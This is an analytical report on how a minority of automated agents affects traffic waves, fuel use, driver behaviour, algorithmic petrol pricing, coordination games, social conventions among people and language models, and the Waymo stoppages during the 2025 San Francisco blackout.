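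For each journey with an average speed below 50 mph, Ji and colleagues calculated a smoother version that started and finished at the same places, times and speeds. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original, because it would have run into the car in front, and it could never fall more than a set distance behind. They then estimated the emissions of both versions of each journey with the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model, in which CO₂ emissions and fuel use fall by the same percentage.

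With a limit of 0.1 mile (161 metres), passenger cars saved an average of 9.8 to 14.1% of CO₂, depending on the lane. Nitrogen oxides, which form mainly when engines work hard, fell by 29 to 36%. The CO₂ saving was about 28% greater in the two right-hand lanes than in the two left-hand lanes. Trucks, which mostly use the right-hand lanes, could save 26 to 32%.

A small gap was enough to get much of the benefit. With the gap limited to 32 metres, the CO₂ saving was still 6 to 11%. In one example journey, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 miles increased the saving only from 11.3 to 13.9%. Small gaps are more practical because other drivers tend to cut into long ones.

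The possible saving also varied from day to day, from about 2.5% to 17.5%, with an average of 11.6%. It was lowest on 6 June, when an incident further along the road had closed several lanes. On the days with the largest possible savings, the waves were fairly light and cars typically met only one or two. The possible saving was smaller in worse traffic because a car cannot smooth out a long, deep slowdown without leaving an enormous gap. When Ji and colleagues applied the method to 211 journeys on an Italian motorway, the saving was only about 3.2%, but that recording covered just 0.54 miles and they warn against comparing the two roads.

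The study also helps explain the ring's large fuel saving of 40%. Waves were far more frequent there than on a highway, so there was far more waste to remove. Ji and colleagues estimate that ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real highway. One of their example cars on I-24 met eight waves in 772 seconds, or one every 97 seconds, compared with about one every 17 seconds on the Arizona ring.

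The I-24 figures are a benchmark of what is possible, and no fleet has achieved them. For each smoothed car, the calculation uses data from the whole journey, which no real controller has in advance. It also treats each car separately and leaves out any effect on the drivers behind.

When only a small share of cars is automated, most of the potential fuel saving comes from the drivers behind them. Suppose that 2% of cars drive as smoothly as the benchmark and that each saves 11.6% of its fuel. If no other cars benefit, traffic as a whole saves 0.23%. If each automated car also passes on half of its saving to the 25 cars behind it, the total is 3.1%. If every car benefits in full, the total is 11.6%. Ji and colleagues think that many cars smoothing traffic together might save even more than the benchmark. Forecasts for the same 2% share could therefore differ fifty-fold depending on how far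 the smoother driving spreads to the cars behind, which the Nashville test has not yet measured reliably.

### How many days would settle the matter

Judging such a test means comparing the likely size of the effect with how much traffic varies anyway. Ji and colleagues' 40 daily figures for the share of fuel that smoother driving could save lie between 2.5 and 17.5%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 4 percentage points. Total fuel use per kilometre probably varies more, because weather and the number of vehicles also affect it.

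Even with the optimistic figure of 3.5 points, a team comparing one day with automated cars to one day without them would need a true saving of about 14% to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than the benchmark saving on an average day, so comparing Tuesday with Friday could not have settled the question even if the weather had been the same.

With more days, a standard formula gives the number needed in each condition as about 15.7 × (standard deviation / true saving)². This again assumes an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the usual 5% significance level:

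| True saving across all traffic | Days in each condition, if the standard deviation is 3.5 points | Days in each condition, if it is 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 22 |
| 3% | 22 | 86 |
| 1% | 193 | 770 |

Detecting a 3% saving would therefore take at least 44 weekday mornings, or about nine weeks. Detecting a 1% saving would take about a year and a half, even with the lower variation.

A test that compared the controller on and off within the same morning would need fewer days. On the ring, the researchers switched one car's driving rule on and off within minutes. On a highway, the same 100 cars could drive every morning, with the controller on for half of the rush hour and off for the other half, and a coin toss could decide which came first. Rain or a busy day would then usually affect both halves. If this halved the variation, the test would need only a quarter as many days. The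 team would have to discard the data from around each switch, because one loop takes about half an hour and waves last even longer. It would also need enough mornings for the coin tosses to balance out the normal rise and fall of rush-hour traffic.

The team would also have to decide whether people or ordinary ACC should drive the cars when the controller is off. The first option compares the controller with human driving, and the second compares it with the automation that carmakers already sell. A forecaster needs both comparisons, because the cars that get a wave-damping controller will increasingly be ones that would otherwise have ACC.

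The measure of success should cover every vehicle in every lane, including lanes without automated cars. It should include both fuel per kilometre and throughput, since a fleet could save fuel by slowing everyone down. The team should choose the measure before the test begins, because choosing it afterwards leaves too much freedom to pick a favourable result. When Hayat and colleagues compared seven distances ahead of one car with seven behind it, the 49 results ranged from a 74% drop in variance to a 6% rise.

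## Allowing for the reactions of drivers and owners

The formula for the critical share treats the human gain and the automated gain as fixed numbers, but both can change once automated cars join the traffic. Other drivers can move into the gap that a smoothing car opens, or follow the car more closely than they would follow a human driver. The car's owner can shorten the gap or switch the system off.

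The earlier calculation, which used made-up gains of 1.05 for people and 0.5 for automated cars, shows how much each reaction could matter. With those gains, one automated car in 15 was enough. If the driver directly behind each automated car follows too closely, with a gain of 1.15, the critical share rises only to one in 13, because just one driver in each group has changed. But if cut-ins keep forcing the automated car to brake and its gain rises to 0.8, the critical share rises to one in five. If half the owners switch the system off, twice as many cars must be equipped.

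### Drivers who fill the gap

When another driver cuts in, an automated car loses room it needs to absorb the next slowdown. At 50 km/h, a two-second gap is 28 metres. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it, 11.5 metres remain, and the automated car has to drop back by about 16 metres. Driving 5 km/h slower for 12 seconds would do this, but would send a new disturbance to the drivers behind. Driving 1 km/h slower for a minute restores the same distance almost unnoticed, but leaves the car short of room in the meantime.

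Few field tests count cut-ins. Drivers in *CAN Coach* (2021) experienced an average of 2.6 each in nearly an hour, but they were on a remote freeway, so the figure is a poor guide to rush hour. AAA's testers in Los Angeles had so many cut-ins that they stopped using longer gap settings.

On I-24, a close cut-in could switch off the Toyota's controller without any action by the driver. Hayat and colleagues then had the driver open a suitable gap by hand and switch the controller back on. If the controller switched off in traffic too slow for it to restart, the driver carried out its commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the screen. INFORMS (2023), the American operations-research society, reported a concern that large gaps could anger other drivers.

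*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the effect of cut-ins on fuel economy. A lead car replayed one of six recorded drives on I-24, and 200 simulated cars followed it in one lane. Either 8 or 20 of the 200, evenly spaced, used a learned controller that could open a gap of 120 metres, or more at high speed. In half the simulations, cars could cut in or leave the lane. The chance of a cut-in depended on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead, in a pattern fitted to data from I-24.

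The table shows the increase in miles per gallon for all the traffic, compared with human drivers alone.

| Recorded drive | 4% automated, no lane changes | 4% automated, lane changes | 10% automated, no lane changes | 10% automated, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free flow) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
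| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

On average, lane changes removed about a sixth of the gain at both the 4% and 10% shares. The loss was much larger on the drives where smoothing could help most. At 4%, drive 5 lost half its gain, and at 10%, drive 6 lost more than a third. A forecast based on single-lane simulations is therefore likely to be least accurate for the worst waves.

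On drive 6, with lane changes and 4% of vehicles automated, throughput fell by 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues describe the fuel result as a cut in energy use of over 15%, but a 15.4% rise in miles per gallon means 13.3% less fuel. They also found that throughput was highest when human drivers could fill the gaps. Cut-ins therefore undo some of the smoothing but recover some of the road space it uses.

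The real losses could be larger, because the simulation never inserts a car dangerously close and its drivers do not learn. Real drivers who discover that certain cars always leave room may start to look for them. The simulation also leaves out the neighbouring lanes, so it cannot show what happens in the lane a driver has just left.

Automated cars can cause the same problem. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) describes open-road tests of five cars that can change lanes under software control. Their lane changes commonly made surrounding vehicles slow sharply enough to start a wave.

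### Driving near a car that people believe is automated

A driver who trusts the car ahead to brake gently may follow it more closely, which makes waves grow faster. Under the car-following rule used earlier, with k₁ and k₂ at 0.2, shortening the time gap from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds raises the peak gain from 1.12 to 1.23.

Drivers' reactions to an automated car seem to depend on what they believe about it. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ten drivers followed an automated car and a human-driven one at up to 60 km/h. When the drivers could tell the cars apart, some trusted the automated car and followed it more closely, some distrusted it and left more room, and others drove as usual. When the two cars looked alike, there was no significant difference in how the drivers followed them.

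Drivers may also react to how the car ahead moves. Zhang and Talebpour (2023), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, analysed an experiment in which nine drivers followed a car without knowing what controlled its speed. The car replayed either a human driver's recorded speeds or the generally smoother speeds that an automated car would have chosen in the same place. The drivers kept different distances in the two cases, and their behaviour was less random when the car replayed the automated speeds. If random variation in human driving starts many waves, this reaction would help prevent them, though only one driver is directly behind each automated car.

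People may react more strongly when the automated car is behind them. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 men on a quiet Dutch road. The men encountered a test car that either looked ordinary or carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional driver drove it the same way each time, so any difference in the men's reactions came from what they believed about the car.

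The participants waited at the roadside as the car approached, and signalled the last moment they would pull out in front of it. They accepted smaller gaps when the car appeared to be self-driving. Among those who then heard positive information about the car, the average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. When participants moved back in after overtaking it, they left a gap of 1.3 seconds if they had heard positive information, compared with 1.7 seconds if they had heard none.

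When the drivers followed the automated car, half left more room than usual and half left less, with no significant difference overall. The satellite receivers were accurate only to about 4 metres, so they could have missed a small change. Soni and colleagues suggest that people rely on the automated car to keep a safe distance when it is behind them, but must keep that distance themselves when they follow it. If so, cut-ins are a bigger concern for smoothing cars than tailgating, and they are also more damaging in the calculation above.

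Data from streets with driverless taxis seem to agree, but they are hard to interpret. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings made by Waymo's cars for cut-ins. The median gap was 7.58 metres in 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car, and 9.57 metres in 3,172 cut-ins ahead of nearby human drivers. A similar difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds. However, gaps below 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%.

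Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car were typically travelling 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest from this that some drivers exploit a car they expect to give way. But a faster car is pulling away as it enters the lane, so it needs less room. Waymo's cars also tend to leave longer gaps, which may attract different kinds of cut-in.

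The distances themselves are doubtful. By the paper's own definitions, the smallest distance during a lane change cannot exceed the gap at entry, yet the median smallest distance ahead of Waymo cars is 12.1 metres. The recordings are also old for a 2026 study. They come from a dataset introduced in a 2021 paper, so they are weak evidence about people who now meet driverless taxis every day.

An average can also change when nobody's behaviour does. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator and raised the share of automated trucks from 20% to 80%. The time that drivers spent following at less than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. It fell because drivers left longer gaps behind trucks at every share, and they spent more time behind trucks as the share rose. Their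 gaps behind each type of vehicle stayed the same, so the fall does not show that they became more cautious.

The participants were recruited from a university and wore virtual-reality headsets, and earlier studies on real roads found that people follow trucks more closely than cars. The size of the change may therefore be different on a motorway. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 simulator study by Reddy and colleagues in which drivers seemed to leave shorter gaps behind automated cars, so the evidence on tailgating conflicts.

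If much of drivers' reaction comes from believing that a car is automated, the reaction should be weak around a car that looks like any other, such as the Nissans and Toyotas on I-24, and stronger around a driverless taxi with visible sensors. A law requiring automated cars to carry a sign could therefore change how they affect traffic, even if their software stayed the same.

### Why owners may choose the wrong setting

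The owner of a smoothing car accepts a longer gap ahead and other drivers cutting in, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Benjamin Seibold, an I-24 researcher, presented this as an advantage in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), saying that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road". *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes wave damping as altruism built into the controller's goal.

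Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a smoothing car saves 11.6% of its fuel and that each of the 25 cars behind it saves half as much. The smoothing car's owner then receives about 7% of the total saving. In a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour, each car that cuts in and stays ahead delays the owner by about two seconds. Ten such cars add only 20 seconds, but cut-ins are easy to notice, and a driver who sees ten of them may still choose the shortest gap setting, which amplifies waves most.

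Private and shared interests can coincide. They nearly did in the calculations by Alanqary and colleagues, but those calculations assumed that the cars had perfect information about the traffic ahead.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a good collective result. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* applies it to a simulated ring the size of the one in the Nagoya stadium. Each human driver weighs progress at a preferred speed against the risk of a collision. A traffic authority sets the preferred speed of one automated car to maximise the long-run average of

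average speed − ω × (speed of fastest car − speed of slowest car)

where ω is the weight that the authority gives to smoothness.

With 30 cars on the ring, traffic jammed when the automated car's preferred speed was above about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). It flowed fairly smoothly at settings between 2.5 and 6.3 m/s, but below 2.5 m/s the automated car slowed everyone down. The best setting was close to 6.3 m/s, well below the human drivers' preferred speed of 10.5 m/s. Across different numbers of cars, the best setting raised average speed by 5.6 to 20.5% and reduced the difference between the fastest and slowest cars by 54 to 82%.

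The best speed setting is therefore right at the point where jams begin to form. A slightly lower setting slows traffic a little, but a slightly higher one can bring the wave back, as happened on the Arizona ring. The paper's conclusion that approximate enforcement would be good enough seems safe only when the errors are on the slow side, and an owner in a hurry will set the speed too high.

The paper calls the results "Pareto improvements", which normally means someone gains and nobody loses. Here it means that average speed and smoothness both improve. The difference hardly matters on a single-lane ring, where nobody can overtake and every car has the same average speed in the long run. On a motorway, an owner who holds back can lose places to drivers who don't.

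The model also leaves out the private buyer's choice, because the authority controls the automated car. The paper suggests that an authority could run such cars itself, recommend a speed to drivers with ACC, or set an advisory speed for everyone. The ACC option relies on what the paper calls the "unproven willingness" of drivers to follow the recommendation. The I-24 test did not measure that willingness either, because the experiment required its drivers to use the controller.

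A safety or emissions regulator could require ACC to pass a string-stability test at every gap setting it offers. Owners could then no longer choose a setting that amplifies waves, though they could still switch the system off. They would give up less if carmakers met the rule by making ACC respond more strongly to the speed of the car ahead instead of lengthening the gap.

Paying owners could work because other drivers benefit much more than the owner does. Suppose a commute uses 1.6 litres of fuel. On the optimistic figures above, the owner saves about 0.19 litres and the 25 drivers behind save a total of 2.3 litres. A payment worth half a litre would more than triple the owner's reward and still cost far less than the other drivers save. The payment would have to depend on how the car drives, because otherwise owners could collect it and still follow at a short gap.

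Truck fleets have a stronger reason to take part. A haulage company pays for the fuel of all its trucks, so it keeps more of the benefit when several travel together. Trucks could also save more than cars from smoother driving. However, they would do little to smooth traffic in the lanes they seldom use.

### Can small gaps and well-chosen speeds avoid the cost?

A car that could damp waves while keeping a short gap would lose less time and attract fewer cut-ins. Ji and colleagues found that limiting the extra gap to 32 metres kept much of the possible emissions saving. Keane and Gao (2019), in *Increasing Traffic Throughput by Controlling Autonomous Vehicles at Low Penetration Rates*, showed that tuning the controller can also raise everyone's speed. On their simulated ring, the average speed was 11.4 m/s without control, 14.1 m/s with one car using FollowerStopper's standard settings, and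 14.5 m/s after they optimised those settings.

However, the optimised car did better by opening a larger gap, because the standard settings left too little room to remove the wave completely. There was also no neighbouring lane from which other drivers could cut in. Lichtlé and colleagues likewise found that allowing a larger gap saved more energy but usually reduced throughput.

The 32-metre result assumes each car's whole journey is known in advance, so the car can slow down early and needs less room. The cars on I-24 had only delayed traffic data. In one of Lichtlé's simulations, removing these data reduced the gain in miles per gallon only from 20.0% to 16.9%, which suggests that the controller relied mainly on its own sensors and a large gap.

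Small gaps are reasonable in light traffic waves, but a car without good advance information will need more room in deep ones. A forecast should not combine the fuel saving of a 120-metre gap with the cut-in rate of a 30-metre one.

Even a modest loss of throughput can outweigh the benefit. Suppose smoothing cars reach an already full bottleneck with long gaps still in front of them, and throughput there falls by 5%. In a lane that normally carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, an extra 180 vehicles would be waiting after a two-hour rush, and the last driver would arrive about six minutes later. Smoothing cars therefore need to close their gaps before they reach the bottleneck.

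### Signs that reactions are undoing the effect

The clearest warning that drivers and owners are reacting in ways that reduce the benefit is that it shrinks over several months while the share of equipped cars stays the same or rises. A one-week trial cannot detect this, because drivers and owners need time to learn.

The cars' records can show whether owners or other drivers are responsible. If owners use the controller for less of each journey, or increasingly choose the shortest gap, the active share is falling even if sales are not. Frequent shutdowns just after another car cuts in would point to other drivers.

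Counts of cut-ins in front of automated cars are informative only when compared with counts for ordinary cars that leave the same gap in the same lane at the same speed. Otherwise, a high count may mean only that the automated cars leave more room. If the difference between matched cars grows over time, drivers are probably learning to target the automated ones. Analysts should compare following distances separately for each type of vehicle ahead, since the average distance in Chen and colleagues' study changed only because the mix of vehicles did.

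Cameras above the road can also measure the automated car's gain in real traffic, where other drivers cut in. If the gain is higher there than on a test track, the forecaster should recalculate the critical share before concluding that the software is at fault. The cameras need to cover the neighbouring lanes too, because if traffic becomes smoother in one lane and rougher in the next, the disturbance may only have moved.

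## Checking the pattern in other human systems

In traffic, each driver responds mainly to the car ahead, so one steady car in the right place can interrupt a wave. Competing shops respond to several others at once, and people settling on a name for something respond to a different person each time. If a few automated agents also have large effects in these systems, the traffic results are less likely to be specific to the way cars follow one another.

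The five cases below differ in structure, but they are not a representative sample, because researchers and journalists tend to write about systems where automated agents had a noticeable effect. They therefore show how a minority of agents can change a system, but not how often this happens.

### Three bots in a colour-matching game

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, put simple software agents, or bots, into groups of people who had to solve a puzzle together. Each group filled a network of 20 positions, a few with many neighbours and most with only a few. Players chose green, orange or purple and could change at any time. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours' colours, and they earned less the longer the group took. If the group hadn't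 succeeded after five minutes, the game stopped and nobody got a bonus.

Groups often got stuck. A player with one green, one orange and one purple neighbour clashes with one of them whatever colour the player picks. The clash ends only if one of those neighbours changes colour, but a neighbour with no other clashes has no obvious reason to make a change that looks wrong locally.

In most sessions, three bots replaced three of the people, a share of 15%. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot took the colour that was least common among its neighbours. Some versions broke this rule 10% or 30% of the time and picked a colour at random. The researchers put the bots in the three best-connected positions, in the three least-connected ones or in random ones. Shirado and Christakis list the result of every session in their supplement:

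| Bots' positions | Random choices | Groups that solved the puzzle | Median time (seconds, limit 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | – | 20 of 30 | 232 |
| Best connected | 0% | 12 of 20 | 171 |
| Best connected | 10% | 17 of 20 | 103 |
| Best connected | 30% | 10 of 20 | 298 |
| Least connected | 0% | 10 of 20 | 267 |
| Least connected | 10% | 13 of 20 | 159 |
| Least connected | 30% | 14 of 20 | 71 |
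| Random | 0% | 9 of 20 | 300 |
| Random | 10% | 11 of 20 | 269 |
| Random | 30% | 10 of 20 | 297 |

Only one of the nine designs did significantly better than people alone. It put bots in the best-connected positions, had them choose at random 10% of the time, and cut the median time by 56%. Bots in the same positions brought no clear gain when they made no random choices, and only half the groups finished when the bots chose at random 30% of the time. In all three designs with randomly placed bots, groups solved a smaller proportion of puzzles than people did by themselves, though those differences could easily be due to chance.

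The evidence that design matters is stronger than the evidence for this particular design. The fastest median in the table, 71 seconds, came from very noisy bots at the edge of the network, where six of the 20 groups never finished. Some networks were also much easier than others, with between 6 and 13,824 possible solutions. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance was 0.5% for the winning design and about 10% for the noisy bots at the edge. A cautious threshold for comparing nine designs is about 0.56%, so the winning design only just passes.

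The bots worked partly by changing how people played. Well-connected bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes, but the people around them experimented less, and the remaining clashes lasted longer. Bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. With 10% randomness, the best-connected people experimented more, those at the edge experimented less, and clashes ended sooner, even between two people with no bot nearby. Similarly, a car that smooths traffic mostly benefits drivers who never see it.

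The bots helped by being slightly erratic in a group that was too settled, which is almost the reverse of how a smoothing car helps traffic by driving more steadily than people do. Steadiness therefore doesn't make an agent helpful in every system. A designer has to find out what keeps the group in its bad pattern and which response would break it.

Among the all-human groups, those whose three best-connected players occasionally made a "wrong" choice, as the bots did, solved the puzzle most often. As with the trained driver on the Arizona ring, the benefit came from the behavior and did not depend on automation.

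Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots among them were noisier. Players free to choose their neighbours might have dropped the most useful ones. In a further experiment with 340 people, labels showed which neighbours were bots, and groups typically took 153 seconds instead of 103. Shirado and Christakis found no significant difference and concluded that the bots had the same effect when visible. But with 20 groups in each condition, a real slowdown of that size could go undetected.

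Bots can also change who is connected to whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which players could give something up to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines in such games. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, a better result than with the other bot strategies.

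### Petrol stations that both use pricing software

In German petrol retailing, a single automated agent seems to change very little. Pricing software, which updates a station's prices using data on rivals, costs and sales, became widely available there in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, so researchers and the software can track prices closely.

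The working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used these records for 2016 to 2018. No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the team inferred it from the stations' behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. Among stations where the frequency changed, it rose from about six price changes a day to nine. Around 30% of stations qualified as adopters.

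The most informative comparison covers postcodes with exactly two stations. The margin, which is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, averaged 8.4 cents a litre where neither station had adopted. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Stations using the software | Postcodes | Change in average margin (cents per litre) |
|---|---|---|
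| Neither | about 780 | – |
| One | about 390 | −0.8 (−2.4 to +0.8) |
| Both | about 100 | +3.2 (+0.8 to +5.6) |

Margins rose by 38% when both stations were automated, although the range runs from about 10% to 66%. There was no detectable change when only one was. Stations that adopted the software but had no rival in their postcode also showed no significant rise in their average margin. If the software simply predicted demand better, their margins should have risen too.

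The likely mechanism is a faster response to price cuts. A station that cuts its price by a cent gains customers until its rival responds. If the rival matches the cut at once, the station earns a cent less on every litre and gains no customers. Where both stations had adopted automated pricing, Assad and colleagues found that each was more likely to match a cut immediately, while responses to price rises did not change. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. A single adopter cannot remove the incentive to cut prices, presumably because its slower human rival is still worth undercutting.

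Margins began to rise only about a year after the second station adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the software gradually learned that undercutting does not pay. Software that had failed to learn how to compete should have produced high margins from the start. A six-month trial would have missed this rise, even in postcodes where both stations had adopted.

Stations chose whether to adopt, and adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition. The team therefore estimated the effect from the part of adoption that could be predicted from the share of the same brand's other stations that had adopted. This works only if a brand's decision affects local margins solely through the software. A brand that changed its general pricing policy in the same year would distort the result, though it is less clear why such a change would raise margins only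 where the rival had also adopted. The estimate for both stations also rests on only about 100 postcodes, and the researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies involved.

The pattern held after a substantial revision of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that also looked for changes in how stations responded to oil prices and the weather. In that version, the share of adopters fell to about 20%, and the average effect of adoption on margins rose from 9% to 15%. Margins still rose by almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted. The final version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, reports that margins in three-station markets also rise only if all three stations adopt.

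This all-or-nothing rule makes the national effect accelerate. If stations adopt independently of one another, the proportion of two-station markets in which both have adopted is the square of the national share:

| Stations that have adopted | Two-station markets with both | Average rise in margin across all two-station markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 24% |

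A forecaster who drew a straight line through the effect at 20% adoption would predict a 6% rise at 80%, a quarter of the figure in the table. The curve for cars that smooth traffic bends the other way. In the calculation for a line of 20 cars, the first automated car saved more fuel than the next four combined.

### A committed quarter can change a convention

A convention is a habit that people keep because others keep it, such as using a certain greeting or name. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people it takes to overturn one. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Players did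 not know how large their group was, but each group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates, who always used the same new name, whatever the others did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, the new name didn't take hold. By the last round, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using it, and earlier converts had gone back to the old one. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, 72 to 100% of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

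A simplified calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember their last 12 meetings, use whichever name came up more often and toss a coin if the two tie. When 21% are committed to the new name and everyone else starts with the old one, an uncommitted person initially chooses the new name about 1.5% of the time. This makes the new name slightly more common, which creates a few more converts, but the process stops with about 2% of the others converted. When 25% are committed, the initial chance is about 3.4%, which is enough for each round of converts to create more until everybody has switched.

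Centola and colleagues' model works in a similar way, and its tipping point for large groups is 24.3%. They estimated from the players' behaviour that people relied on their last 9 to 13 meetings. A shorter memory lowers the tipping point, because a brief run of meetings with the minority is then enough to change someone's choice. They warn that 25% is not a universal value, and ten groups are too few to establish one. No group had a minority between 21% and 25%, so even for this game the threshold could lie anywhere in that gap.

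The experiment used no automated agents, but the confederates followed a rule that software could easily follow. They were effective because they all promoted the same name. A minority of 25% would have achieved very little if each member had promoted a different one. Copies of a single program could form a committed minority without any coordination because they share a preference.

### Conventions among language models alone

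Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game in which every player was a language model, so the results do not show how people would react to such agents.

Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model, each with a memory of its last five meetings. The names were letters of the alphabet, and the agents were not told in their instructions that they belonged to a group. Groups settled on shared names with all four models tested, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds.

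The share of committed agents needed to make a group switch names ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. With one model, groups abandoned the weaker of two names without any committed agents.

These differences come from biases that a test of one agent could miss. On their first move, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose the letters Q and M about equally often. After failing with M and then Q, they chose M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, this imbalance moved the group towards M. Similarly, the locally stable car behaves well alone but amplifies waves in a line.

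The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their particular thresholds are weak evidence about current systems. How widely the thresholds varied is more useful, because they all came from the same game with the same rules. It isn't safe to assume that a threshold measured for one model holds for its successor, let alone for people.

Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups of people and language models to future work. Shirado and Christakis put bots in groups of people, but the bots could only change colour. A language model can also give reasons, which might win people over faster than repetition does, or put them off once they realise they are talking to a language model. The most direct test would be to repeat Centola's game with language models in place of the confederates, and to tell only some of the groups that the models are there.

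### Many copies of one driver

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes. A public hearing examined the incident in March 2026. The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026) reports that crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

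SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) gives Waymo's fleet in the city as about 1,000. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages", so SFCTA's figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once. Each stop lasted two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

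Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, or between four and five for every reported stoppage. But so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and cars stood still while they waited. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. An emergency dispatcher who called the company's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold.

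Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. A made-up example shows how fleet growth alone could make such checks leave many cars stranded. In the example, 20 operators are on duty, each request takes two minutes, and every moving car makes one request an hour during an outage. The operators can answer 600 requests an hour. With 500 cars, they keep up, and only about 20 cars are stationary at any time. With 1,000 cars, requests exceed that capacity, and the queue grows until about 400 cars are stationary and 600 are moving. Each stopped car then waits about 40 minutes. Doubling the fleet multiplies the number of stationary cars by about 20, although each car behaves as it did before.

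Human drivers in the same number of cars would also have made mistakes, but mostly separate ones. If each of 1,000 drivers has an independent 1% chance of being stuck at any moment, about ten are stuck on average and hardly ever more than 25. If 1,000 cars share a weakness that stops them all 1% of the time, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 are stuck at once. The two fleets would look equally safe in a record based on averages. This example is extreme, since most of Waymo's cars kept crossing junctions. Human drivers in a blackout are not fully independent either, because they all face the same dark signals, but they do not all have to wait for an answer from the same office.

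No one knows how much of the evening's congestion the robotaxis caused. Waymo says the outage and the disabled lights were the main cause of the gridlock and concedes only that its delays contributed. The company has an interest in that account, but a blackout across a third of a city would have caused jams even without robotaxis. The power cut also disrupted phone networks, and Axios emphasises the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff. A lost connection is a different fault from a long queue, but either can stop many cars at once.

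The robotaxis made up a small share of traffic. If, for illustration, 100,000 vehicles were on the city's streets that evening, the whole fleet would have made up only 1% of them. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Many drivers could do this, but it was harder for a fire engine in a narrow street. The robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may need to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the remote service handles each car separately.

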